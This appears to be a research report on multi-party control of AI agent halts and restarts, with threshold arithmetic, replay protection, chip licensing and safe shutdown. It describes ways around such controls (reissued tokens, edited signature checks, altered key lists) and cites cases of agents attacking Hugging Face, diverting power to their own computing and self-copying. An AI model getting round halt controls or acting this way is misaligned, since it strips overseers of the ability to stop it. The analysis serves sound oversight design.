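The sequence number guards against replay, in which someone resends a genuine old order. Suppose two holders restored the agent in March after a false alarm, then halted it for good reason in November. The signatures on the March order are still valid, so if the system didn't check the sequence number, anyone with a copy of that order could restart the agent. When the list of trusted keys changes, The Update Framework requires the new list's number to be exactly one higher than the last, and the software must save the current number to permanent storage. If a system enforcing halts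 and restorations lost that number whenever it restarted, it would again be open to replay.

Fernandez relies on an age limit on orders (five minutes in one test) and a random identifier that the system accepts only once. But his definition of the version with several signatures omits the age limit, so as written it would let someone hold back a fully signed order and use it months later.

Petrie's chips avoid replay by starting the exchange themselves. Each chip contains many small security circuits, each of which generates a random number and sends it out. The approval that comes back, called a licence, works only for that number. This also prevents anyone from collecting approvals in advance.

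None of these checks helps if the order never arrives. The Update Framework acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and the same attacker could block a halt. Petrie uses renewal-based authorization because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero, gains some with each licence, uses it up as it works and stops when none is left, so blocking the connection eventually halts the chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network fault does not stop legitimate work, but a chip with a fresh licence could then run for days after the holders had decided to halt it.

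### Few working examples

Cloud companies already offer approval by several people, though for other purposes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets a customer name a team of approvers and set how many must agree. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that the service holds a protected operation until enough approvers agree, then runs it automatically. A request expires after 24 hours, and not responding counts as a rejection. AWS shows how to use the service for backups and recommends requiring at least two approvals. A day is a reasonable wait for access to a backup but far too long to wait to halt an agent that places an order every minute.

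The approvers vote on a website, where they can read the whole request before confirming their vote with a six-digit code that AWS emails them (AWS, 2026). The customer therefore has to trust AWS to count the votes, and probably also has to trust whoever runs the approvers' email and login accounts. If one administrator at the customer controls all those accounts, that person may be able to cast every vote.

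For AI agents, the published work consists almost entirely of proposals and laboratory tests. Fernandez tested his version, which requires several signatures, on 7,000 simulated events. In 2,000 of them, an attacker with one stolen key tried to meet a threshold of two signatures, and the system rejected every attempt, as one would expect of any program that counts signatures correctly. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records which human authorised an agent's actions, currently has people approve one after another, but its next version is meant to let several approve at once.

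Two other proposals make the agent a signer. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), releasing an agent's job requires signatures from the agent and either the human customer or an underwriter, who insures against losses. Applied to halts, the same rule would let the agent veto its own halt, though it may be sensible for releasing a job. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes agents that hold one share of a signing key while the user's phone holds another, so that every transaction needs both. The user can then cut off the agent by refusing to sign, without having to deliver a revocation notice. A thief who breaks into the agent's computer gets only one share.

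Hardware controls are no further along. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce rules on its use, and suggests that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on licensing AI hardware "currently nascent". The commercial system it cites, Intel On Demand, lets customers buy access to extra chip functions.

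The nearest work on models themselves, *HE-OFT* (2026), lets several organisations fine-tune a model on encrypted data under a key that none of them ever holds in full. Its purpose is privacy, and the working version needs every organisation to take part in decryption. None of these works reports a commercial AI model that can be halted or restored only if several organisations agree.

### Ways around the signatures

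Requiring several cryptographic signatures has an effect only where the signatures are checked. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the agent's program will ignore a halt order that only the wholesaler has signed. But an administrator can still delete the agent's accounts, and the firms that supply its server and model can still cut off its access, because nobody checks signatures before these steps.

Anyone who removes one of these essential parts can stop the agent, but restoring it requires every missing part. If one of them is a credential that comes only from a server requiring two signatures, nobody can restore the agent alone. A threshold can therefore control reissue more firmly than it can prevent withdrawal. For example, the owner of Petrie's chips could unplug them without asking anyone but would need a licence to run them again.

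This protection fails if someone can get the missing part another way. An administrator at the supplier might issue the agent a new token by hand, or edit the program that counts the signatures. If the model's weights are public, the wholesaler can run another copy. To make the check harder to remove, Petrie proposes putting thousands of security circuits in each chip, each controlling a small but necessary operation. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. He estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a large AI chip. Ordinary software rarely has anything comparable, and whoever administers the server can often remove the check in one place.

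Preventing one party from withdrawing on its own takes other means, such as a contract, a law, or running the system where that party cannot reach it, as with the military's copies of Claude. Even in that case, a voting rule would not have stopped the Pentagon from turning off its own copies.

### Changing the holders

Anyone who can edit the list of key holders can take over the scheme. If an administrator at the software firm could add two keys of her own, she could meet the threshold of two by herself. Lowering the threshold to one would have much the same effect. Changes to the list or the threshold therefore need at least as much protection as the halt and the restoration themselves.

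The Update Framework requires both the old and the new key holders to approve a change to the list of holders. If the old list has a threshold of two and the new list a threshold of three, at least two old keys and three new ones must sign the change. The old holders' signatures authorise it, and the new holders' signatures also prove that their keys work. Fernandez lets the enforcing system read the list but not alter it, and every change needs a signed decision. With the AWS service, an administrator can only request a change. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, the request opens its own approval session.

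Even with these rules, two of the three holders could vote to replace the third. If the wholesaler insisted on being a holder to protect itself from the other two, it would want every change to the list to require all three signatures. But then a holder who had lost their key or gone out of business would block their own replacement.

Approvers also become unavailable without anyone noticing. If two members of a 2-of-3 team have left their jobs, the third cannot approve anything, including new members. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test vote every 90 days to find people who no longer respond.

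When too many keys are lost or stolen, the group cannot repair its own list, so someone outside the scheme has to do it. The Update Framework says that if attackers obtain enough of the most important keys to meet the threshold, the replacements should come through a separate channel. Whoever controls that channel or installs the first list can in effect appoint the key holders.

Petrie's chips have no such channel, because their public keys are permanent. If someone destroyed every copy of the private keys, the chips would never work again. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, which need the same protection as the original keys.

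## How does the number of approvals change errors, misuse and delay?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that shutting down some AI systems might require every overseer's consent, while any single overseer could shut down other systems. Choosing between these rules, or a rule in between, requires some arithmetic using how often overseers are wrong and how long they take to respond.

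### Wrongful and missed halts

Suppose the cloud company and an outside auditor join the wholesaler, the software firm and the model provider, so that five holders share the power to halt the purchasing agent. If an alarm is false, each holder approves a halt with probability p = 0.05. If it is genuine, each approves with probability q = 0.9, and the other 10% of the time a holder either misjudges the evidence or never answers. For now, each holder decides independently. All these inputs are illustrative, not measurements from real halts.

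If each of five holders independently has a 5% chance of approving a halt during a false alarm, a 1-of-5 rule wrongly stops the agent in 22.6% of false alarms (1 − 0.95⁵). A 5-of-5 rule wrongly stops it only if all five holders make the same mistake, which happens in about 0.00003% of false alarms (0.05⁵).

For thresholds in between, one has to count groups. The chance that three particular holders approve and the other two refuse is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.000113. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so exactly three approve with probability 0.00113. Adding the much smaller chances that four or five approve gives 0.12%. For any n and k, the formulas are

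wrongful-halt rate = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

missed-halt rate = Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. The first formula adds up every way of getting enough approvals for an unjustified halt. The second adds up every way of getting too few for a justified one.

| Approvals needed (k) | Wrongful halts, per false alarm | Missed halts, per genuine alarm |
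|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring a second approval is well worth it, since it cuts wrongful halts tenfold and adds hardly any missed ones. Requiring a fifth raises missed halts from 8% to 41%, which is far too large an increase to accept for preventing an error that already happens in only one false alarm in 33,000.

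The results in the middle of the table depend heavily on whether holders are available. If each holder approves a justified halt only seven times in ten, perhaps because the alarm comes at night, a 3-of-5 rule misses 16% of justified halts instead of 0.86%.

### Waiting for the last signature

Suppose each holder takes ten minutes to respond on average, and that response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution. This means that a holder who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one. With five holders still to respond, the first answer takes 10/5 = 2 minutes on average. Four are then left, so the second takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes, and so on:

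average wait = 10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + … + 1/(5 − k + 1)) minutes

If everyone eventually approves, one approval takes 2 minutes on average, three take 7.8 and five take 22.8. Waiting for the last holder takes 10 of those 22.8 minutes. Refusals lengthen the wait because fewer people are left to approve. If each holder has a 10% chance of not approving, as before, getting three approvals takes 9.6 minutes on average in cases where at least three holders approve.

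How much this matters depends on what the agent is doing in the meantime. Suppose nine alarms in ten are false and a wrongful halt costs the wholesaler $10,000 in lost business. A genuine incident costs a fixed amount for every minute it continues, and if too few holders approve, it runs for two hours until someone stops it another way. The average cost per alarm is then

0.9 × wrongful-halt rate × $10,000 + 0.1 × harm per minute × average minutes of harm

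Harm lasts an average of 2.3, 5.4, 10.5, 24.2 and 62.6 minutes, including missed halts, as the number of approvals required rises from one to five. The table gives the resulting cost per alarm for four rates of harm.

| Approvals needed | $1 a minute | $100 a minute | $1,000 a minute | $10,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,036 | $2,059 | $2,265 | $4,326 |
| 2 | $204 | $257 | $739 | $5,558 |
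| 3 | $11 | $116 | $1,065 | $10,554 |
| 4 | $3 | $242 | $2,419 | $24,188 |
| 5 | $6 | $626 | $6,262 | $62,624 |

The cheapest rule goes from four approvals to three, then two, then one as the harm gets faster. Requiring all five is cheapest only if the harm costs less than about seven cents a minute. (Propagation delay adds nearly the same cost to every row, so it barely affects which rule is best.)

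The disadvantage of a high threshold is even greater when harm accelerates. Suppose the damage doubles every ten minutes, as it might if an agent were copying itself, and every holder eventually approves. By the time of the halt, the damage has grown on average to 1.2 times its starting level under 1-of-5, 1.8 times under 3-of-5 and 9.1 times under 5-of-5. If the halt under 5-of-5 always came after the average wait of 22.8 minutes, the damage would grow to 4.9 times its starting level. The actual average is higher because the last holder occasionally takes an hour, and those few cases account for most of the damage.

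### Buchanan and Tullock's account of the best voting rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a general version of this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on, and facing two kinds of cost. External costs are what other people's decisions will impose on them. These are highest if any one member can act for the whole group, and fall to zero under unanimity, because the person can then veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

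The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise especially steeply near unanimity because of bargaining. If any three of five holders can approve, nobody can demand much for a signature, since the others can ask someone else. But each holder can hold out for the entire benefit of the agreement if all five must sign.

The book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that a rational person would always prefer unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. The chapter after it, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that if only time and effort mattered, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. Simple majority is just one of many possible thresholds in the model, and Buchanan and Tullock think it would be the best one for only a limited set of decisions.

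Two of their points apply well to AI halts. First, different decisions call for different thresholds, as in the table above. Second, letting any member act is different from appointing one particular person to act. Both arrangements require only one approval, but with the numbers used here, a 1-of-5 rule produces wrongful halts in 22.6% of false alarms and misses 0.001% of justified halts, while a single named holder produces wrongful halts in 5% of false alarms and misses 10% of justified halts.

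Buchanan and Tullock's model fits less well in its treatment of inaction. A veto protects its holder from other people's decisions, but not from an agent that keeps running. Buchanan and Tullock treat the harm from leaving a matter alone as fixed, whereas the harm from leaving a dangerous agent alone grows while the veto holders deliberate. They also assume that people can't predict which side they will be on. A model provider knows that any order to halt its model will be directed at it, and will favour a high threshold for that reason. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where one predictable coalition starts with a clear advantage.

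### The unilateralist's curse

The high rate of wrongful halts under 1-of-5 is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of the paper's scenarios, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays the particles, which affects the whole world.

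In their model, an action has some true value V, and each party's estimate of it is V plus a random error. Parties act if their own estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful and each party has probability p of thinking otherwise, then the chance that at least one of N parties acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action's true value V is −1 and the parties' estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of 1, each party has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. When any party can act alone, the chance that someone acts is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If a majority of the five had to agree, the chance would be 3%.

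The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form. When any one party can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, adding parties makes it more likely that one will mistakenly block a good action. Under a 5-of-5 rule, if each holder independently has a 10% chance of failing to approve a needed halt, the same formula shows that 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, or about 41%, of those halts will be missed.

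Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The parties can pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't communicate, each can discount its own estimate of the action's value by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one example, a party deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but should require 0.54 if one other party could also act and 1 if three others could. The parties can also defer to a rule, such as a law, a majority vote or a decision by one designated member. In the model, majority voting does almost as well as letting someone who knows the action's true value decide.

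The second remedy is useful where several companies can each stop an agent alone, because it requires no voting system. If the cloud company sees an alarm and knows that the other four have examined the same alarm and left the agent running, it should consider whether they know something it doesn't. But their inaction is evidence only if they have examined the alarm. OpenAI's inaction during the July attack on Hugging Face was no evidence that the attack was harmless, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

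A more general objection to the principle of conformity, the advice to hold back from acting alone, is that history doesn't support it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes this argument and points out that the paper it criticizes concedes the point. The paper does say it is unclear whether the principle would have done good in the past, and gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. But it adds that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independent action.

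That answer weakens the case for conformity in halting AI, where deference may still be the larger problem. Perez's incident data are skewed towards missed halts, but they include many cases in which someone could have stopped a system and did not. If people who can stop a system already hesitate to do so, telling them to hesitate more could do harm.

### When the holders make the same mistake

Under the assumptions so far, more holders are always better. Moving from a 3-of-5 rule to a 4-of-7 rule cuts wrongful halts from 0.12% to 0.02%, missed halts from 0.86% to 0.27%, and the average wait from 7.8 minutes to 7.6. With enough holders, both error rates approach zero. This is a form of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and errs independently.

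The proviso about independence rarely holds. Suppose a forged log misleads all five holders together in 2% of false alarms, and they judge the other 98% independently as before. The wrongful-halt rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × (the earlier rate)

The chance that a false alarm causes a wrongful halt is then 24.2% with one required approval, 2.1% with three and 2.0% with five. No threshold can bring it below 2%. Going from three approvals to five now prevents a wrongful halt in about one false alarm in 900, but still raises the missed-halt rate by 40 percentage points. Missed halts also have a minimum rate. If all five holders rely on one alert service that is down during 2% of genuine incidents, even a 1-of-5 rule will miss that 2%.

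Condorcet assumed that only the truth about the defendant links the jurors' votes. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain that this assumption fails in a courtroom because the jurors have all seen the same evidence, which also links their votes. More jurors can settle what the evidence suggests, but they can't correct misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. The same tension arises when choosing holders, because those who all read the full log and talk to the same engineer will each judge better than holders who know little, but will also tend to be wrong together.

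Holders may also ask AI models to read the logs, and different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.77, and 2.8 if it is 0.2.

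A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between models that were individually more accurate, so better models may not bring more variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or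 about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values, and were not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them. All four studies used questions with known answers, and answering those is quite different from deciding whether to halt an agent. The results are still a good reason not to count three models as three independent opinions.

Having more holders can also make each one less careful. Ghaffarzadegan (2008, *How a System Backfires*) simulated adding guards to a security system to test political scientist Scott Sagan's claim that extra guards can reduce security. Sagan gave three reasons: errors that affect all the guards at once, shirking by guards who count on the others, and people taking more risks because they feel protected. The simulation supported two of these reasons.

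Even moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of a vote. Suppose each of the five holders assumes that the others will check the log, and so wrongly approves 20% of false alarms instead of 5%. A 3-of-5 rule then produces wrongful halts in 5.8% of false alarms, which is worse than the 5% from one careful holder deciding alone. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that arguments like Sagan's show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some could still bring a substantial benefit. Both points also apply to the number of holders.

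Holders' independence depends mostly on what they don't share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that checks may fail together if they share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption, and that their number alone provides little assurance. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could rely on the supplier's delivery records instead of the wholesaler's log, so a forged log would not mislead every holder. The holders could submit their votes before seeing anyone else's. They should not all work for the same person, as the officials behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic did. Each of these steps takes time, and a fast-moving harm may leave time for only one or two.

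### Voting logic in industrial plants

Chemical plants and pipelines use the same kind of rule with sensors in place of people. An automatic safety system shuts the equipment down when enough of its sensors report danger. It can fail by shutting down for no reason (a false trip) or by not shutting down when it should. Engineers write "1oo2" when one out of two sensors must report danger and "2oo3" when two out of three must.

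*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) shows how missed shutdowns relate to false ones. If M of N sensors must signal danger to cause a shutdown, then N − M + 1 of them must not signal danger to prevent a false one. This is also the size of the blocking group when M of N parties must approve a shutdown.

The table uses Ye's formulas for false trips and, for failures to respond, the formulas in *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of lecture notes. The inputs are illustrative. Each sensor gives a false reading once every ten years and silently breaks once every fifty years. False readings take three days to fix, technicians test every sensor once a year, and 5% of failures affect all the sensors at once.

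| Arrangement | False trips | Chance of not responding to a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | One every 10 years | 1% |
| One out of two | One every 5 years | 0.06% |
| Two out of two | One every 190 years | 2% |
| Two out of three | One every 180 years | 0.09% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree gets most of both benefits. Nearly all the remaining false trips come from the 5% of failures that affect every sensor together, and Ye's simplified formula gives the same false-trip rate for every threshold of two or more. Similarly, a forged log that misleads every approver sets a minimum error rate that requiring more approvals can't reduce.

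The floor is a worst case, because a shared cause may affect only some of the sensors. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, adjusts for this. With its correction factors, requiring all five sensors to agree gives an eighth as many shared-cause false trips as requiring three of the five. Those factors are for hardware, but three of five holders might likewise believe a misleading log while the other two don't. A higher threshold would then prevent some of the shared mistakes, but it would also lead to more missed halts.

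This logic suits automated monitors that watch an AI agent. Two out of three monitors could pause the agent within seconds, before any person has read the alert. The logic suits people less well because, unlike sensors, they can have a stake in whether the system keeps running. Engineers can also look up a sensor's failure rate in industry databases, but no such record exists for a group of companies sharing the power to halt a system for the first time. The formulas also don't account for an opponent who deliberately makes all the sensors fail together.

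deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose having several AI models vote on decisions in a similar way, and want the models to differ in design, training data and supplier. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth takes it for a person. The car drives on. A majority rule gives equal weight to both errors here, even though braking for a bag is usually much less serious than hitting someone. For an emergency stop, a lower threshold makes more sense.

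Ye warns that operators of industrial safety systems may bypass a system, temporarily or permanently, if frequent false trips make them lose trust in it. The industry's safety standard therefore requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept. A business that has lost three days' trade to wrongful halts will be similarly tempted to bypass its agent's halt, so the parties to an AI halt could agree on a similar figure.

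A plant can also use different thresholds for detecting danger and acting on it. In Ye's pipeline example, two of three sensors must detect dangerous pressure, but then either of two valves can stop the flow. For the purchasing agent, that would mean requiring several approvals for the decision, then sending the order to both the agent's server and the services that accept its credentials, so that the agent can still be stopped if one of them fails to respond.

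If either of two switches can stop the agent, testing one in January and the other in July, rather than both in January, makes it 38% less likely that both are broken when needed.

### Bribery and coercion

The binomial formulas assume that holders make mistakes at random, so they don't apply to bribery. An attacker will start with whoever is cheapest to bribe or easiest to frighten. The attacker must control k holders to force a halt and n − k + 1 to block one. The last two columns show the results if the attacker controls only one of the five holders and the other four judge independently as before.

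| Approvals needed | Holders who can force a halt | Holders who can block a halt | Wrongful halts if one holder always approves | Missed halts if one holder always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.0006% | 100% |

The 3-of-5 rule is the only one of the three under which two corrupt holders can neither force a halt nor block one. In general, it takes at least 2f + 1 holders to prevent f corrupt ones from doing either. deVadoss and Artzt use a stricter formula from computer science, 3f + 1, because their models must reach agreement by exchanging messages, and a malicious model can send conflicting messages to different peers. If one trusted system counts signatures on a single order, 2f + 1 is enough.

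Whether bribery is more likely to force a shutdown or block one depends partly on who stands to gain. A competitor of the wholesaler might pay to have the agent halted during a busy week. A company that earns millions from a dangerous system has a reason to pay a holder to refuse a shutdown, and under 5-of-5 one refusal is enough. The company may itself be a holder, and then it can refuse without paying anyone. Renewal-based authorization swaps the number of holders needed to force a halt with the number needed to prevent one. If all five must renew the agent's permission, one bribed holder can stop the agent by not renewing.

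Coercion is often easier than these counts imply, because one threat can reach several holders. A government that can threaten one company with prosecution can usually threaten every company in its territory. Someone who steals or resets several holders' logins can also supply several approvals alone. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) analyses a 2-of-3 approval rule in which the approvers share a system for recovering lost credentials. Whoever controls that system can supply both required approvals. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an administrator who can reset three holders' logins can also block a halt by locking all three out.

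## Should stopping and restarting need the same approvals?

Letting any one of five holders halt the purchasing agent is fast, but under the earlier assumptions it stops the agent in 22.6% of false alarms. The holders can keep most of the speed if any one of them may order a narrow, short halt, but several must agree to extend it or to restore the agent's access once they have revoked it.

This arrangement makes sense if a mistaken short halt does little damage and is easy to undo, and if a wrongful restart is worse than a wrongful pause. Both conditions are plausible for the wholesaler, which can survive an hour without ordering stock but might not survive a faulty agent regaining access to the company's bank account. Both are much less certain in a hospital.

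### An hour to decide

What happens by default when a pause expires matters at least as much as the number of votes required. Suppose any of the five holders can pause the purchasing agent for an hour. If the agent then resumes unless three holders vote to extend the halt, a holder acting alone can stop it for only an hour. If it instead stays off until four approve a restart, the holder who paused it needs just one ally to keep it off indefinitely.

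A sensible compromise is to pause the program during the hour and have services suspend its credentials without cancelling them. If fewer than three holders vote to extend the pause, the agent resumes its work. If three do, they revoke the credentials, and a restart then needs three approvals too.

The table compares this rule with the cheapest single threshold at each rate of harm, using the earlier inputs. The assumed cost of a wrongful pause is $500 if it lapses after an hour and $10,000 if the holders extend it. If too few holders extend a justified pause, the agent does another two hours of harm.

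| Harm per minute | Cheapest single threshold, cost per alarm | Any holder pauses, three extend |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 (four approvals) | $112 |
| $100 | $116 (three approvals) | $145 |
| $1,000 | $739 (two approvals) | $448 |
| $10,000 | $4,326 (one approval) | $3,472 |

The two-stage rule is better when harm builds up quickly, but when harm is slow it does worse because the wholesaler still pays for many needless pauses. If harm costs $1,000 a minute, requiring two approvals from the start becomes the better choice once an hour's pause costs more than about $1,900.

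The time limit has to be much longer than people usually take to answer. If holders take ten minutes on average, a one-hour halt lapses too early in 0.9% of genuine incidents, nearly always because too few holders would ever have approved. A ten-minute halt lapses too early in 24%.

OpenAI has adopted a different default since the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous, and that staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The activity is therefore paused if staff are still undecided, but the agent may keep working until then. At four tool calls a second, the rate in Deochake's small test, an agent could make 7,200 calls in 30 minutes. Looking back, OpenAI judges that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before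 the break-in. If so, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would still have come in time.

### When stopping does damage

Some systems are dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, which holds material under heat and pressure, often mid-reaction. If someone cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, backed by automatic systems that bring it to a safe state. In an emergency, a US federal court can order a dangerous workplace operation to stop, but the people needed to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay.

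After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted rules that let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. With an AI system, one person with shutdown authority could do both if their order started a prepared shutdown sequence, because they wouldn't need to know which part to switch off first.

On a railway, a stopped train is a danger to the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail, which would go off under the next train and warn its driver. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop.

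That is safer, but passengers may think nobody has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen climbed out on to the track. Someone who orders an AI agent to stop and sees it still running might likewise resort to something cruder, such as cutting off the server. The system should at least confirm that it has received the order and show how far the shutdown has progressed.

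A stop can also fail after it appears complete. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes supplied by a running engine. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

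An orderly stop of the purchasing agent would block new tasks, deal with queued orders, save the logs and then revoke the credentials. Revoking them first might leave nobody able to cancel a duplicate order. But if the agent is actively working against its owner, the services should cut it off at once, and people should close the open orders by hand.

### Hospitals, power grids and cyber defence

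A short halt can harm patients at a hospital that uses AI to decide whom to treat first in an emergency, unless staff can still make those decisions themselves. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when AI stops, such as sorting patients, authorising payments or supplying water. He finds that the continuity rules he checked for American hospitals, electricity companies and banks cover emergencies and recovery but do not require an organisation to be able to work without AI.

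A halt is also not always easy to undo. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. Grid operators would need a way to take over the agent's job before anyone switched the agent off.

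In cyber defence, the attacker keeps working while defensive agents are halted. OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the July intrusion. An order halting every agent on Hugging Face's systems could have removed part of its defence during the attack. It is also less clear in cyber defence that wrongly restarting an agent is the worse mistake, because a defensive agent with a known flaw may still be better than none.

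An attacker may target the stop mechanism itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists a related open research question: how to protect an off-switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems. If any of five holders can order a halt alone, an attacker needs to steal only one holder's key.

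Systems like these need a tested fallback before any party gets the power to halt them alone. Without a fallback, it would be safer to let a single party restrict particular functions but require at least two approvals for a full stop.

### When permission runs out

Under renewal-based authorization, a system stops by default when its permission runs out. Heartbeat credentials work in much the same way over seconds, with a parent agent in place of the holders. Similarly, Victorian railway drivers who ran over a warning charge had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

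This reverses who has to gather support. Suppose m of n holders must renew. If r of them refuse, at most n − r can approve, so renewal fails when

n − r < m, or equivalently r ≥ n − m + 1

If four of the five holders must approve, two refusals stop the system. The table also shows how often the system would stop by accident if permission lasted a day and each holder independently failed to answer 5% of requests.

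| Approvals needed to renew | Refusals that stop the system | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | One every 91 years |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | One every 2.4 years |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8 a year |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 83 a year |

People who worry about misuse will want a high threshold for renewal, because anyone trying to keep a dangerous system running must then persuade nearly every holder. But a high threshold also makes it easy to stop a useful system. If all five holders must renew, any one of them can stop the system alone, which shared control is often meant to prevent. A threshold of three out of five protects equally against both dangers, because it takes three holders to keep the system running and three to stop it.

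Longer permissions reduce accidental stops but delay deliberate ones. With weekly renewal, the four-of-five rule would cause about one accidental stop a year instead of eight, but the holders might have to wait almost a week for a refusal to take effect, so they would need a separate halt order for emergencies. Because the expiry date is known in advance, the system can warn its users and wind down its work before then.

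### Off-switches inside chips

Petrie's proposed AI chips would enforce renewal in hardware, because their security circuits work only while they have an allowance from a recent licence. When a circuit's allowance runs out, the circuit stops doing its job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip, and the chip produces faulty results. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so restarting it requires a new licence.

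This is more like cutting a chemical plant's power than shutting it down in an orderly way. Petrie describes no procedure for winding down work in progress, so the software would have to track its remaining allowance and finish before it ran out. A scheme from the research organisation RAND would instead reduce a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. That might be enough to save records, but hardly enough to run a hospital's AI.

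Petrie does not settle who should issue the licences, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. He suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that a thief could not unlock the chips with one stolen key. If four of five parties must sign, a thief needs four keys, but any two parties can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Backup copies of the keys don't help if the holders still have their keys but refuse to sign.

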